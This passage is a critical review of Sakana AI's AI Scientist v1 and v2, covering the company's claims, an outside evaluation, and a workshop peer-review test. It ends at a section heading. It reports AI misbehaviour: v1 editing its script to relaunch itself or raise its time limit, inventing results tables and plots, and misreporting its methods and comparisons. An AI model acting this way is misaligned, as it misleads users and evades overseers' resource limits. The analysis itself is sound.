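# Criticisms and independent evaluations of Sakana AI's AI Scientist

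## What Sakana claimed in August 2024 and the first objections

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do machine learning research and write it up as papers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released it on 13 August 2024 with the Foerster Lab for AI Research at the University of Oxford and with Jeff Clune and Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia. AI Scientist-v2, a successor that works differently, followed in 2025. The August 2024 program is AI Scientist v1, or v1 below.

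In a blog post published with a 185-page paper, Sakana announced "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". It credited v1 with "discovering novel contributions in popular areas" of machine learning, at about $15 a paper. It also presented a second program, the Automated Reviewer, which scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection with what the company called "near-human accuracy". Sakana said that v1, when run on the strongest language models, could produce papers that this reviewer would rate "Weak Accept" at a top machine learning conference.

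Most of these phrases have a narrower meaning in the paper than in the post, and the steps of a run show why.

### From template to paper

To start a run, the user supplies a template containing the code for a small working experiment, a script that plots its results, a prompt describing the task, one or two example ideas, and an empty paper layout. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used three templates. The first trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise from a random starting point step by step. The second trained a small language model on Shakespeare and two other text collections. The third concerned "grokking", which is when a neural network starts to get unseen examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

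The program then prompts a language model, told to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student", to propose ideas. The model receives the template's code and the list of earlier ideas. It returns a title, an experimental plan, and its own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues had four language models each generate fifty ideas per template, in addition to the seed ideas.

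The model then checks whether each idea is new by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. It gets up to ten rounds of queries and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. The prompt tells it to be a harsh critic, but also to count an idea as new if the search has found no paper that overlaps with it significantly, so an idea can pass because the search missed the relevant papers. The model that proposed the idea also judges it. On the grokking template, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged all 51 ideas to be new, including the seed idea that a person had written.

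v1 uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits existing code at a language model's direction, for its experiments. Aider plans a list of experiments and changes the script, then v1 runs the script and returns the results or the error message. Each idea gets at most five experiments, with four attempts at each and a limit of two hours. Aider keeps lab-journal-style notes, rewrites the plotting script, and then writes the paper section by section, with instructions to use only real results and citations. It gets twenty more rounds of searching Semantic Scholar for references. v1 cannot process images, so it writes about its figures without seeing them.

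Last, the Automated Reviewer, which runs on GPT-4o, generates five reviews of the paper's text and merges them into one, with scores and a decision. In the system's design, these reviews feed back into idea generation, and Sakana's post compared the resulting loop to the human scientific community. To save time, Lu and colleagues instead generated the ideas in parallel, without waiting for reviews, and noticed no drop in the average score. This suggests that the feedback had not been contributing much.

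V1 needed no human intervention between the template and the finished PDF, so it is fair to call that part of the process automatic. But someone first had to choose the topic, data, baseline and measure of success, and write working code. Sakana's post describes v1 as "free to explore any possible research direction", though the model was prompted to expect no further resources or datasets. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, later counted the user's work on the experimental pipeline as a limit on the system's autonomy. Sakana has a reasonable defence, since many doctoral students also start from a supervisor's topic and code, and v1 often added plots and metrics that its template lacked. However, v1 could not get another dataset, as a student could.

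The claim about "Weak Accept" shrinks in a similar way. On the review form of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that rating is a score of 6, roughly the average for an accepted paper. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the best papers of the four models, with these results:

| Template | Ideas, with seeds | Passed novelty check | Finished papers | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
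| Diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Language modelling | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |

Lu and colleagues ran v1 twelve times, once for each pairing of model and template, and every paper that scored 6 came from the same run. They wrote in their abstract that v1's papers can "exceed the acceptance threshold", but the highest score they list only equals it. None of the ten papers they chose to display scored above 5. Sakana's own program gave all the scores, and its "near-human accuracy" was measured by comparison with real decisions on 500 papers from an earlier conference.

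The $15 figure is the cost of a run, mostly language model fees, divided by the number of papers it produced. It does not include the cost of people's time preparing templates or checking results.

### The showcased paper

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" is the first example paper in Sakana's post, and Lu and colleagues discussed it in a long and fairly candid case study. v1 generated the idea in the sixth round of a run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the diffusion template, where the task is to reproduce simple two-dimensional shapes, including a pair of moons and a dinosaur.

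A diffusion model contains a network, the denoiser, that estimates how much noise to remove at each step. The paper proposed putting two such networks side by side. A "global" branch takes a point x as it is. A "local" branch takes an upscaled version of x, which should help it with fine detail. A third, smaller network sets two weights, w₁ and w₂, which add up to one and change with the timestep t, that is, with how far the denoising has got:

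output = w₁(t) · global(x) + w₂(t) · local(upscaled x)

The language model gave this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, and the idea passed the novelty check.

The resulting 11-page paper uses KL divergence to measure how far the distribution of generated points is from the true one, so lower is better. On the dinosaur the figure fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers against the experiment logs, and they matched. On the moons the figure worsened from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper lists this as a "3.3% improvement".

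The code has a bigger problem. The upscaling layer turns a point's two coordinates into four numbers, but the local branch reads only the first two. These are just linear combinations of the original coordinates, with no second scale, so the program lacks the mechanism described in the title. Lu and colleagues call this a "subtle error". They suspect that any real gain comes from something closer to a mixture of experts, a well-known design in which several networks specialise and a gate weighs their outputs. The gain may also come from the model's size, since it runs two denoising networks where the baseline runs one, and bigger models often do better regardless of the theory behind them. Lu and colleagues raised the same suspicion about another of the ten papers, "StyleFusion", and conceded that v1 has trouble running comparisons that hold the number of parameters equal.

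The other flaws they admitted are smaller. The paper lists its hardware as V100 graphics processors, but v1 had no access to that information, and the experiments actually ran on H100s. The paper also refers to results as "Run 2", a label left over from the log, and reports every intermediate experiment. Its bibliography has only nine entries.

The Automated Reviewer scored the paper 5 and recommended rejection. Its review listed missing theory, computing cost and simple datasets as weaknesses, although Sakana had imposed the datasets. The review requested more detail about the upscaling but did not mention that the upscaling did nothing. It also described the "autoencoder aggregator" as poorly explained, although no such part appears in the idea or in the code changes that Lu and colleagues reproduce. Lu and colleagues concluded that v1 performed like "an early-stage ML researcher who can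 competently execute an idea" but may not understand why it works. "Competently" seems generous, because the paper's second branch is wired up wrongly.

### Readers of the papers, and people who distrusted the whole idea

Objections arrived within days. In an Ars Technica article, *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime*, Edwards (2024) collected several from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. JBarrow, a commenter writing as a journal editor, called the generated papers "garbage" and would probably have rejected them without sending them out for review, because they contained "very limited novel knowledge" and cited very little related work.

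Readers cannot check an anonymous editor's credentials, but the complaint about citation hardly depends on them, given those nine references. Novelty was harder to judge in August 2024. Lu and colleagues believed that the dual-scale direction had not been widely studied, but they also pointed to earlier work that had the same purpose and used other methods on higher-dimensional data.

In the last week of August, Jimmy Koppel, an MIT graduate at the firm Mirdin, posted a long thread analysing the quality of the output. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) pointed librarians and publishers to it. By 16 October, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) had summarised the opinion of experts who had read the papers, which was that they were trivial, poorly reasoned, and in places made up. The same episode relayed a defence from v1's creators that hallucinations accounted for less than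 ten percent of the output. This defence doesn't help much, because readers can't tell in advance which parts are hallucinated, and a paper can be worthless even if most of its sentences are true.

Much of the early criticism did not depend on what was in the papers. Another Hacker News commenter, zipy124, who wrote as an academic scientist, argued that reviewers have to trust authors about their data and code, and that if a program produces both, a human must check everything, which takes at least as long as doing the work. Sakana's own case study gives this some support, because the people who found the upscaling error had themselves published research on diffusion models. zipy124 also expected "academic spam", a worry that Edwards reported under the heading "Endless scientific slop". That phrase is the article's own, though it has since been repeated as if a critic had said it.

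Edwards also argued that language models in general can rearrange what was in their training data but need a human to recognise which rearrangements are useful. That was a judgement on the models of 2024, and one could reach it without reading any of v1's papers. Bergstrom and West object on principle in *The AI Scientist*, an online lesson written after the first wave of objections. They argue that a paper is only a means to human understanding, so mass-producing papers would be misguided even if the papers were rigorous. They also make one factual charge, that v1 misreports the methods of its own experiments. A minor example is that it names the wrong graphics processors.

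*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (Mowshowitz, 2024) falls somewhere between the two groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, worked mainly from Sakana's account of v1 and noted the positive spin and invented details in the case study. He also passed on a verdict of "terrible AI slop" from unnamed human reviewers. Lu and colleagues had written that v1 could produce hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week. Mowshowitz replied that such papers mostly have negative value. People write them on the way to writing better ones, he argued, and a program that does not improve gains nothing from writing them. A commenter disagreed, arguing that machine learning has advanced largely by accumulating small improvements of this sort. Mowshowitz also suggested that Sakana submit some of the papers to a top conference to test whether they were good enough, since a high score from its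 own reviewer need not mean a high score from people.

Much of Mowshowitz's post, like the Ars Technica headline, concerned runs in which v1 changed the experiment script so that it relaunched itself, or raised the time limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana listed these runs as "bloopers" and advised users to run v1 in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. Mowshowitz saw an early case of an AI system grabbing resources. A detailed comment below the post, by a user called nostalgebraist, argued that the time limit was apparently in the file v1 was told to edit, and that nothing in the released prompts put it off limits. That reading fits the published prompts better. Lu and colleagues admitted to "minimal direct sandboxing", so Sakana's researchers had not followed their own advice at the time. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats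 the admission, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same episode as happening in a "controlled sandbox".

### What Sakana had already conceded

On launch day, Sakana published a list of shortcomings that covers a fair part of what critics later said. According to the post, v1 can implement its ideas incorrectly or compare them unfairly with baselines, producing misleading results. It also makes critical errors in evaluating results and has trouble telling which of two numbers is larger. Some of its plots are unreadable, and some tables run off the page.

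In the paper, Lu and colleagues also report that v1 often produced very similar ideas, across runs and even across language models. Their tables show that 616 ideas led to 290 finished papers. Some ideas on the language-modelling template "effectively cheat" by leaking into the model's input the text it should be predicting, which makes the scores look impressive. An early version of the writing prompt required ablation studies, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. When v1 had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table of results. The team changed the prompt to allow only results that v1 had observed, but one of the ten showcased papers still contains an invented plot, and two lack a related-work section.

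The disagreement, then, was less about the flaws than about how to describe a system that had them. In its post, Sakana wrote of novel contributions and a new era of discovery but did not mention invented results. In the paper, the same team gave advice that the post left out: readers should not take v1's scientific content "at face value" and should treat its papers as hints for people to follow up.

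Both documents leave open whether such a system could ever have a groundbreaking idea, and both predict that better language models will remove many of the faults. Some outsiders found this prediction more interesting than the papers. In his newsletter *Import AI 383*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) noted the hallucinations and lack of justification, and regarded v1 as a toy but also as an early sign of what was coming.

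For v1, Lu and colleagues recommended that "one should manually check the implementation before trusting the reported results". They had released the code, so outsiders could run v1 on their own problems and check the implementation themselves.

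## The 2025 evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart

Joeran Beel, a professor at the University of Siegen in Germany, spent part of a sabbatical in October 2024 with Min-Yen Kan's research group at the National University of Singapore. They installed and tested v1 during the visit with Moritz Baumgart, a Siegen undergraduate who worked remotely, according to *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a page by Kan's group, WING. Most of the early critics had read papers that Sakana picked, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave v1 a problem of their own and examined all of its output in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. To their knowledge, nobody outside Sakana had published a comprehensive assessment based on running the program.

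The study exists in several versions. The first preprint, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), is dated 20 February 2025 and includes a statement that the work had no connection with Sakana. A revision with a slightly different title followed within days. The paper then appeared in SIGIR Forum, a periodical for researchers who work on search and recommendation, as "Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist: Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?". The contents page of SIGIR Forum (2025) lists it under "Opinion Papers". That label fits the second half of the paper, which consists of proposals to the research community, better than the first, which describes an experiment.

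### The set-up

Baumgart, then in the third year of a bachelor's degree, did all the installation and coding. He had strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning. The topic was "green" recommender systems, or ways to cut the energy that recommendation algorithms use.

Beel and colleagues had expected to give v1 only a prompt, but found that it also needed a template and that the code had to follow a special format. They were specialists who had read Sakana's announcement, so their surprise is some evidence that the announcement led readers to overestimate v1's autonomy.

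Their template trained FunkSVD, a simple recommendation algorithm. It assigns a short list of numbers to each user and each film, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small corrections, each based on a few known ratings. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of 100,000 film ratings, with 80% used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The template measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between a predicted rating and the real one, so lower is better.

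The team prompted the AI Scientist for novel ways to "optimize energy-efficiency", using the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model. They also wrote two seed ideas. The first was to adapt the learning rate, the size of each correction, during training. They knew this was not new and included it to show the direction they wanted. The second was e-fold cross-validation, a recently proposed way to test models with less computation.

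### Twelve ideas, seven experiments

v1 added ten ideas of its own, and its novelty check passed all twelve. Micro-batching, which means computing each SGD correction from a small group of examples, is a well-known technique. So are adaptive learning rates and hybrid matrix factorisation, another of the ten. Beel and colleagues allow that some of the ideas may be new within recommender systems, but regard many as existing techniques carried over to this algorithm. In earlier trials v1 had sometimes marked an idea as not novel, so the check does not simply pass everything.

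Beel, Kan and Baumgart blame the mistakes on keyword matching without deeper synthesis of the literature. This explains the micro-batching case well enough, since papers on the same technique may use other terms, such as "mini-batching", but it does not explain the e-fold cross-validation case. Semantic Scholar had papers containing that exact phrase, and a keyword search for it should have found them. Unless the database added those papers after the run, the language model either chose poor queries or misjudged the results.

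Five of the twelve experiments then failed because v1 could not fix errors in its code, often cycling between faulty versions. The abstract reports this as a 42% failure rate. But both human-written ideas ran, so v1 failed on half of the ideas it generated itself. One of the failures was micro-batching, the study's main example of false novelty, so that idea never became a paper.

| Idea | Written by | Characters added in first pass | Net change over next four passes |
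|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold cross-validation | Team | 818 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | Team | 95 | 1,202 |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | v1 | 538 | 0 |
| Green metrics | v1 | 168 | 417 |
| Quantised SGD | v1 | 1,173 | 408 |
| Time-aware early stopping | v1 | 392 | 4 |
| Sparse-aware SGD | v1 | 524 | 1 |
| Factor pruning | v1 | Failed | |
| Interaction priority | v1 | Failed | |
| Micro-batching | v1 | Failed | |
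| Cluster-aware SGD | v1 | Failed | |
| Hybrid matrix factorisation | v1 | Failed | |

This failure rate was broadly consistent with Sakana's own runs, where fewer than half of the ideas became papers, although some of the rest had failed the novelty check. However, Beel's team had set an easier task, with a script that was about 250 lines long and ran on an ordinary processor.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart counted the characters added in each iteration and reported that each one added only 8% more code on average. The paper's figures support this only for the first pass, which added an average of 529 characters to a script of 6,260. The later passes added 118, 83, 66 and 21, or less than 2% each. The average over all five passes is about 2.6%, so a correct figure would have made the criticism harsher. The abstract of the published version, which Beel also posted online, still gives the 8% figure.

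Neither figure is a good measure of how much v1 explored. The table records net change in length, so replacing a 2 with a 3 counts as no change, and many good experiments just run the same code with a different setting. Checking whether v1 actually changed the setting requires reading the code.

### E-fold cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on data it has not seen. In the usual k-fold form, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the model on it. The average of the k test scores is the estimate. Using ten folds requires ten training runs, and many of them may be unnecessary if the first few scores agree.

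E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed k with a number e, chosen during the process to be as small as possible while still giving a reliable estimate. If it works, it produces about the same score as k-fold with fewer training runs and less electricity.

v1 planned to try e at 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its code left e at 2 throughout, so the comparison between settings compared nothing. It also did not re-run the k-fold baseline. It then presented e-fold as having performed better than k-fold.

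Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible because e-fold changes only how a model is measured. Choosing fewer folds cannot make FunkSVD better at predicting ratings, so any lower error v1 found could not have been due to the method. A lower error can still turn up by accident. The first preprint suggested statistical noise or a wrongly executed baseline as the cause, but the revision dropped that sentence.

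This is the most damaging example in the study because it contains three separate failures, any one of which should have stopped the paper. A researcher who looked at the output would have noticed that the four settings gave identical results, and one who understood the idea would have known that it offered no accuracy gain. v1 wrote the manuscript anyway and did not cite the existing papers on e-fold. It made two of the errors Sakana had listed on launch day, even though people had explained the idea to it.

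### Seven manuscripts

All seven completed experiments led to manuscripts of six to eight pages. Beel and colleagues found between two and nine references in each, with a median of five. Only five of the 34 references were from 2020 or later, and a general deep learning textbook appeared frequently. Beel and colleagues judged the related-work section poor in every manuscript.

Four of the seven manuscripts had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated passages, or the placeholder "Conclusions Here" in place of conclusions. Four had wrong or hallucinated numbers, including performance results and settings that did not match the experiment. The study does not distinguish numbers that v1 miscopied from numbers it made up. That distinction would be useful because Sakana had rewritten its prompt to prevent invention. None of the manuscripts gave confidence intervals or significance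 tests.

One of them described an algorithm as energy-efficient because it had a better RMSE and cut training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use went up. A time difference of less than 1% could easily come from whatever else the computer was doing, and v1 neither tested for that nor discussed the extra memory. The study's abstract seems to describe the same case as "consuming more computational resources", which is true of the memory but not of the time.

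Beel and colleagues also argue that an energy-saving method should be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. This objection is weaker than the one about e-fold, since stopping training early, for instance, can both save energy and prevent a model from fitting its training data too closely. The template may have contributed to the problem, because its stated measure was RMSE while the prompt's goal was energy efficiency. A good student would have noticed the mismatch and asked how to measure energy, but v1 had no way to ask for clarification.

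The team concluded that reputable conferences and journals would probably reject all of this work. They thought an undergraduate might still pass a course with it if the instructor did not look closely at the code.

### The Automated Reviewer on seventeen papers

Sakana's Automated Reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. Some of its reasons were sound, such as thin theory, but it also criticized the use of a single small dataset, which the team, not v1, had chosen. It missed the repeated text, the absent sections and the faulty results. According to Beel and colleagues, it found none of the truly serious problems.

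They then modified the program to review ten human-written papers from OpenReview, a website where conferences publish reviews and decisions. Human reviewers had accepted five of these papers and rejected five, but the Automated Reviewer rejected nine. Over the whole test it rejected sixteen of seventeen papers, so its verdict on v1's manuscripts is weak evidence of their quality.

The figures for the human papers are inconsistent. Both preprint versions state that the AI Scientist rejected nine papers, including four that people had accepted, and that people had rejected the one paper it recommended. But if people had rejected that paper, all five papers they accepted must be among the nine. Either "four" should be "five", or the recommended paper was one that people had accepted.

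The slip matters because one reading puts the Automated Reviewer below chance and the other puts it above. A common way to score such a reviewer is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that it judges correctly. On the first reading, it got none of the five accepted papers and four of the five rejected ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 40%. On the second, it got one of the five accepted papers and all five rejected ones right, for 60%. Tossing a coin would give 50% on average.

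With ten papers, neither result is far enough from chance to mean much, and Beel and colleagues present the test only as "indicative". It suggests that the reviewer may reject papers too readily, but it cannot overturn Sakana's figures from 500 papers. They also question using human reviewers as the standard, since human reviewers often disagree with each other. A program that disagrees with them may be wrong, or it may be applying the stated criteria more strictly. Beel and colleagues would prefer that experts judge the reviews for consistency and validity.

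### What a paper cost

Language model fees for the whole experiment came to $42, or $6 for each of the seven manuscripts. The upper end of the abstract's "$6–$15" range is Sakana's figure, which the team considered realistic for more demanding experiments.

The larger demand was on people's time. Installation took about five hours, writing the template took fifteen, and generating seed ideas, checking outputs and refining results took another ten. Excluding installation, that makes 25 hours for seven manuscripts, or about three and a half each. Most of this time doesn't depend on the number of papers, so the average would be much lower for seventy, but a single paper would still require the template.

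Beel and colleagues estimate that a comparable paper would take a student 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, and conclude that v1 is 3 to 11 times faster. The human figures are guesses, as nobody timed a student on the task. The comparison also treats the e-fold manuscript as finished. Anyone relying on one of these papers would need more hours to find its errors, as the commenter zipy124 predicted in August 2024.

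### A student's replication

Artur Papoyan, another Siegen student, repeated the exercise in 2025. Beel's Intelligent Systems Group lists the work among its machine learning course projects. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan used the same dataset, the same version of GPT-4o and nearly the same task, but asked v1 for five ideas instead of ten.

Three of eight runs (38%) failed, though Papoyan rightly warns against reading anything into the difference from the earlier study's 42%. Papoyan informally judged all five ideas to be already known, but v1 marked four of them as new. The five runs that finished produced papers with a median of four references. Two references were from 2019, and none were more recent. Several papers had empty frames containing file names instead of plots. One paper about batch size cited unrelated work on the Transformer, the network design behind modern language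 models. In the earlier study, the micro-batching run had crashed without producing a paper.

Each paper cost about €9 in fees and took about three hours to produce. Beel's team left electricity out of their costs. Papoyan estimated the electricity cost at about 10 cents a run, based on the laptop's rated power, so including it would barely change the total.

The replication makes it less likely that the first study's findings came from a single unlucky run. It cannot show that the findings hold elsewhere, because Papoyan was at the same university as the first team, used the same data, model and topic, and took a course that Beel taught. Papoyan also planned to compare the numbers in each abstract with the tables, but does not report how many were wrong or invented, so the finding of four in seven comes only from the original study.

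### How far the results carry

Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one research area, one template and a fixed pair of seed ideas. They do not list their choice of language model as a limitation, though Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced the best papers in Sakana's runs and might have reduced the number of crashed experiments. The template was also a first attempt by an undergraduate. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning researchers, suspected in an article on v1 that a lot of trial and error had gone into Sakana's templates. If so, v1 worked for Sakana partly because of human effort that an outsider would have to repeat.

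The failure rate and the share of papers with wrong numbers are therefore rough figures for one configuration. The findings about design apply more widely, because any user of v1 in this form would have had the same novelty check and would have had to supply a template. Any user would also have lacked a step that reliably catches impossible results, since the only later check was a reviewer that read the text and not the code.

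The e-fold example should be read with some care because Beel and Baumgart helped propose the method. The evaluators cite those papers without pointing out the connection, and some of the earlier e-fold work they criticise v1 for not citing is their own. Their involvement is also why they could recognise the error at once, and the error is clear whatever one thinks of e-fold, since the experiment was meant to test four settings but the value stayed at 2. They published their code and results, so others can check.

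Their overall verdict was much more favorable than these results might suggest. They called v1 "a significant leap forward in research automation" and compared its output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, which they meant partly as praise. A few years earlier, no program could have produced a complete manuscript from an idea. They thought later systems would probably overcome its faults, which they considered technical hurdles. But they also wrote that tools like v1 had little practical value at present, and that nobody should accept papers written entirely by AI for publication yet. They warned of mass submissions and proposed that AI systems publish full logs of their prompts, code changes and abandoned runs, which would have quickly exposed the e-fold error.

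These positions are compatible, but only the low opinion of v1's papers is supported by the experiment. The team did not show the manuscripts to any reviewers or instructors, so the claim that many of them would struggle to tell v1's output from human work is untested. The optimism about later systems is a forecast, and Beel has remained optimistic. In a blog post for the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), Beel called v1 "both flawed and remarkable" and rejected the idea that it was a gimmick. Beel (2026) describes the evaluation as "an eye-opener" and calls for an autonomous laboratory for research on recommender systems.

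Sakana does not appear to have replied to the study directly. Beel's blog post mentions a reply from Sakana's team, but it addressed a separate charge about copied ideas. Weights & Biases reported a talk in which Sakana's Llion Jones called v1 of the system a proof of concept, "Version 0.1", but he was not responding to the study.

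## Passing peer review and the worry about a flood of papers, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Sakana submit some of v1's papers to a top conference. Sakana ran a version of that test in early 2025, but it used a new program, AI Scientist-v2, and submitted the papers to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, where people usually present preliminary work.

### What v2 changed

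v2 does not need a template. In their technical report, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a program that takes a broad topic and writes proposals resembling grant applications. It searches Semantic Scholar while it is still forming an idea, whereas v1 searched only afterwards. It then writes its own starting code, usually with data from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

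V2 searches a tree of experiment versions, whereas v1 made one change after another. Each node holds one version's code, results and plots. V2 runs several nodes at once, for up to an hour each. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images flags a problem in the plots, v2 marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it in a new node. A language model picks the most promising working nodes for v2 to refine.

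The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. The best node from each stage starts the next. v2 also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds so a paper can report averages and spread. Each paper takes from several hours to 15 hours to produce.

The extra freedom makes v2 less reliable. According to Skila AI, a site that describes software repositories, Sakana acknowledges that v2 succeeds less often than v1 and does not necessarily write better papers when a good template exists.

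### Three papers among forty-three

Sakana submitted AI-generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the shortcomings of deep learning at ICLR 2025, one of the field's three main conferences. The conference and the workshop organisers gave permission, and the University of British Columbia gave ethics approval. Everyone agreed beforehand that Sakana would withdraw its papers even if they were accepted. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

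Two of Sakana's three papers, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, did not pass peer review. Reviewers gave the third, "Compositional Regularization", scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10.

That paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. v2 trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. It added a penalty to the training objective. With hₜ for the hidden state at step t and T for the length of the sequence, the paper gives it as:

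penalty = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖², summed from t = 1 to T − 1

The penalty grows as the hidden state changes more between steps. v2's hypothesis was that smaller changes would make the network more compositional. The penalty did not help on artificial arithmetic expressions and sometimes made results worse. v2's original proposal also listed two standard benchmarks, a translation task and a set of geography questions, but the experiments covered only arithmetic.

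The reviewers liked the clear negative result. They asked why the penalty should help and wanted tests on other networks and tasks. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 reported a confidence of 2, which on the review form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

Sakana's staff found more serious problems because they read the code. v2 had applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, rather than to the hidden states. The reviewer who gave the highest score, a 7, had praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden states, which v2 had not done.

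About 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, because v2 drew both at random from the same generator and did not check for duplicates. A network may remember expressions it has seen, so if the penalty had improved accuracy on new expressions by ten points, the whole test might have shown a gain of only about four. The main finding, a negative result, may still be right, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. Yamada and colleagues nevertheless called the paper "technically sound" and a borderline accept for a workshop. They judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

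Idle Words' blog post *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), written by a researcher, was much harsher and gave the paper 2 out of 10. It pointed out that a network could satisfy the penalty perfectly by never changing its hidden state, but would then ignore its input. The embedding version is no better, since it pushes the numbers for neighbouring symbols together and makes "3" and "+" harder to tell apart. The blogger also complained that Sakana's comments on the paper dwelt on minor details. That is unfair to the code review, which found the overlap, but the staff did treat a basic flaw in the idea as a lack of justification.

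### Did the paper pass?

Sakana announced the result in a post titled *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), although it had withdrawn the paper before publication. A footnote defines passing peer review as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers did not conduct a meta-review, the final decision after the individual reviews, and Sakana conceded that they could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage.

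A month later, Yamada and colleagues wrote without qualification that the paper would have been accepted if a human had written it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in Nature in March 2026, is more careful. Its abstract refers to passing "the first round of peer review", and the text reports the organisers' view that they would in all likelihood have accepted the generated paper. The organisers were probably right, because the paper ranked in the top 45% (about 19th of 43) and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions (about 30 papers).

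The acceptance rate is a bigger problem for the claim than the missing meta-review. Suppose Sakana had submitted three ordinary papers, each with an independent 70% chance:

- at least one passes: 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%
- one or none passes: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 22%

One success in three therefore doesn't indicate unusual quality, nor is it good evidence that v2's papers were below the workshop's average. Even a program whose papers passed only 20% of the time would get at least one of three accepted in about half of such tests. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said a mediocre graduate student could get one in three papers accepted at such a venue. Sakana itself had stressed that workshops are easier to get into than main conferences. The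 main ICLR conference accepted 32% of papers that year.

### How much people chose

In March 2025, Sakana AI wrote that its staff "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit. The April report added that they had selected three ideas from about forty, run each several times, and chosen the best manuscript for each. The Nature paper states that the team "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". In its supplement, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the numbers:

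| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared with next row | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled data | 25, shared with row above | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three submissions came from 161 ideas, four times the April figure, and 37 write-ups. People rejected ideas that they thought current language models could not carry out, experiments whose code did not fit the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures. For the pest paper, they also found datasets by hand, changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, and picked an idea that suited one of those datasets.

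None of this contradicts Sakana's statement that nobody edited the papers, but the March account left out most of the selection, which readers needed to know about to judge how autonomous the process was.

Sakana replies that filtering only saved money, since v2 would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many worse ones. Yamada and colleagues compare the staff to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether v2 could produce one paper that passed, not how often it would. The reply answers any suspicion that people secretly improved the papers. It is less convincing as a defence of full automation, because deciding whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is a large part of research.

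Yamada and colleagues add that they could have avoided the final selection by sending all 37 write-ups from v2 to peer review. The workshop had 40 other submissions, so this would have nearly doubled its workload.

Sakana also anticipated criticism of its choice of workshop. It wrote that it chose the workshop for its broad scope, and that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. The second point is correct, but a negative result is useful only if there was some reason to expect the idea to work and the experiment was sound, and this paper was weak on both counts. The workshop also suited a program that often fails to make its methods work.

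### Rival claims to be first

Two other companies had AI-assisted papers accepted at about the same time. Autoscience says that workshops at ICLR 2025 accepted papers by its system, Carl, before Sakana's result. Intology later claimed that a paper by its system, Zochi, had passed review for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. However, people verified the results and communicated with the reviewers.

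Sakana replied that people had written the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other sections, while nobody had edited v2's text. Lu and colleagues make a similar argument in the supplement about Zochi's workshop papers, for which people steered the experiments and made the figures. Sakana has the better case on the amount of human editing.

Sakana's other argument somewhat weakens its own case. The company noted that reviewers had on average recommended rejecting Carl's papers, and that the organisers of a deliberately inclusive track had accepted them anyway. The organisers' decision went against the scores, and Sakana's paper has only scores and no decision from organisers.

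### The Automated Reviewer's 66%

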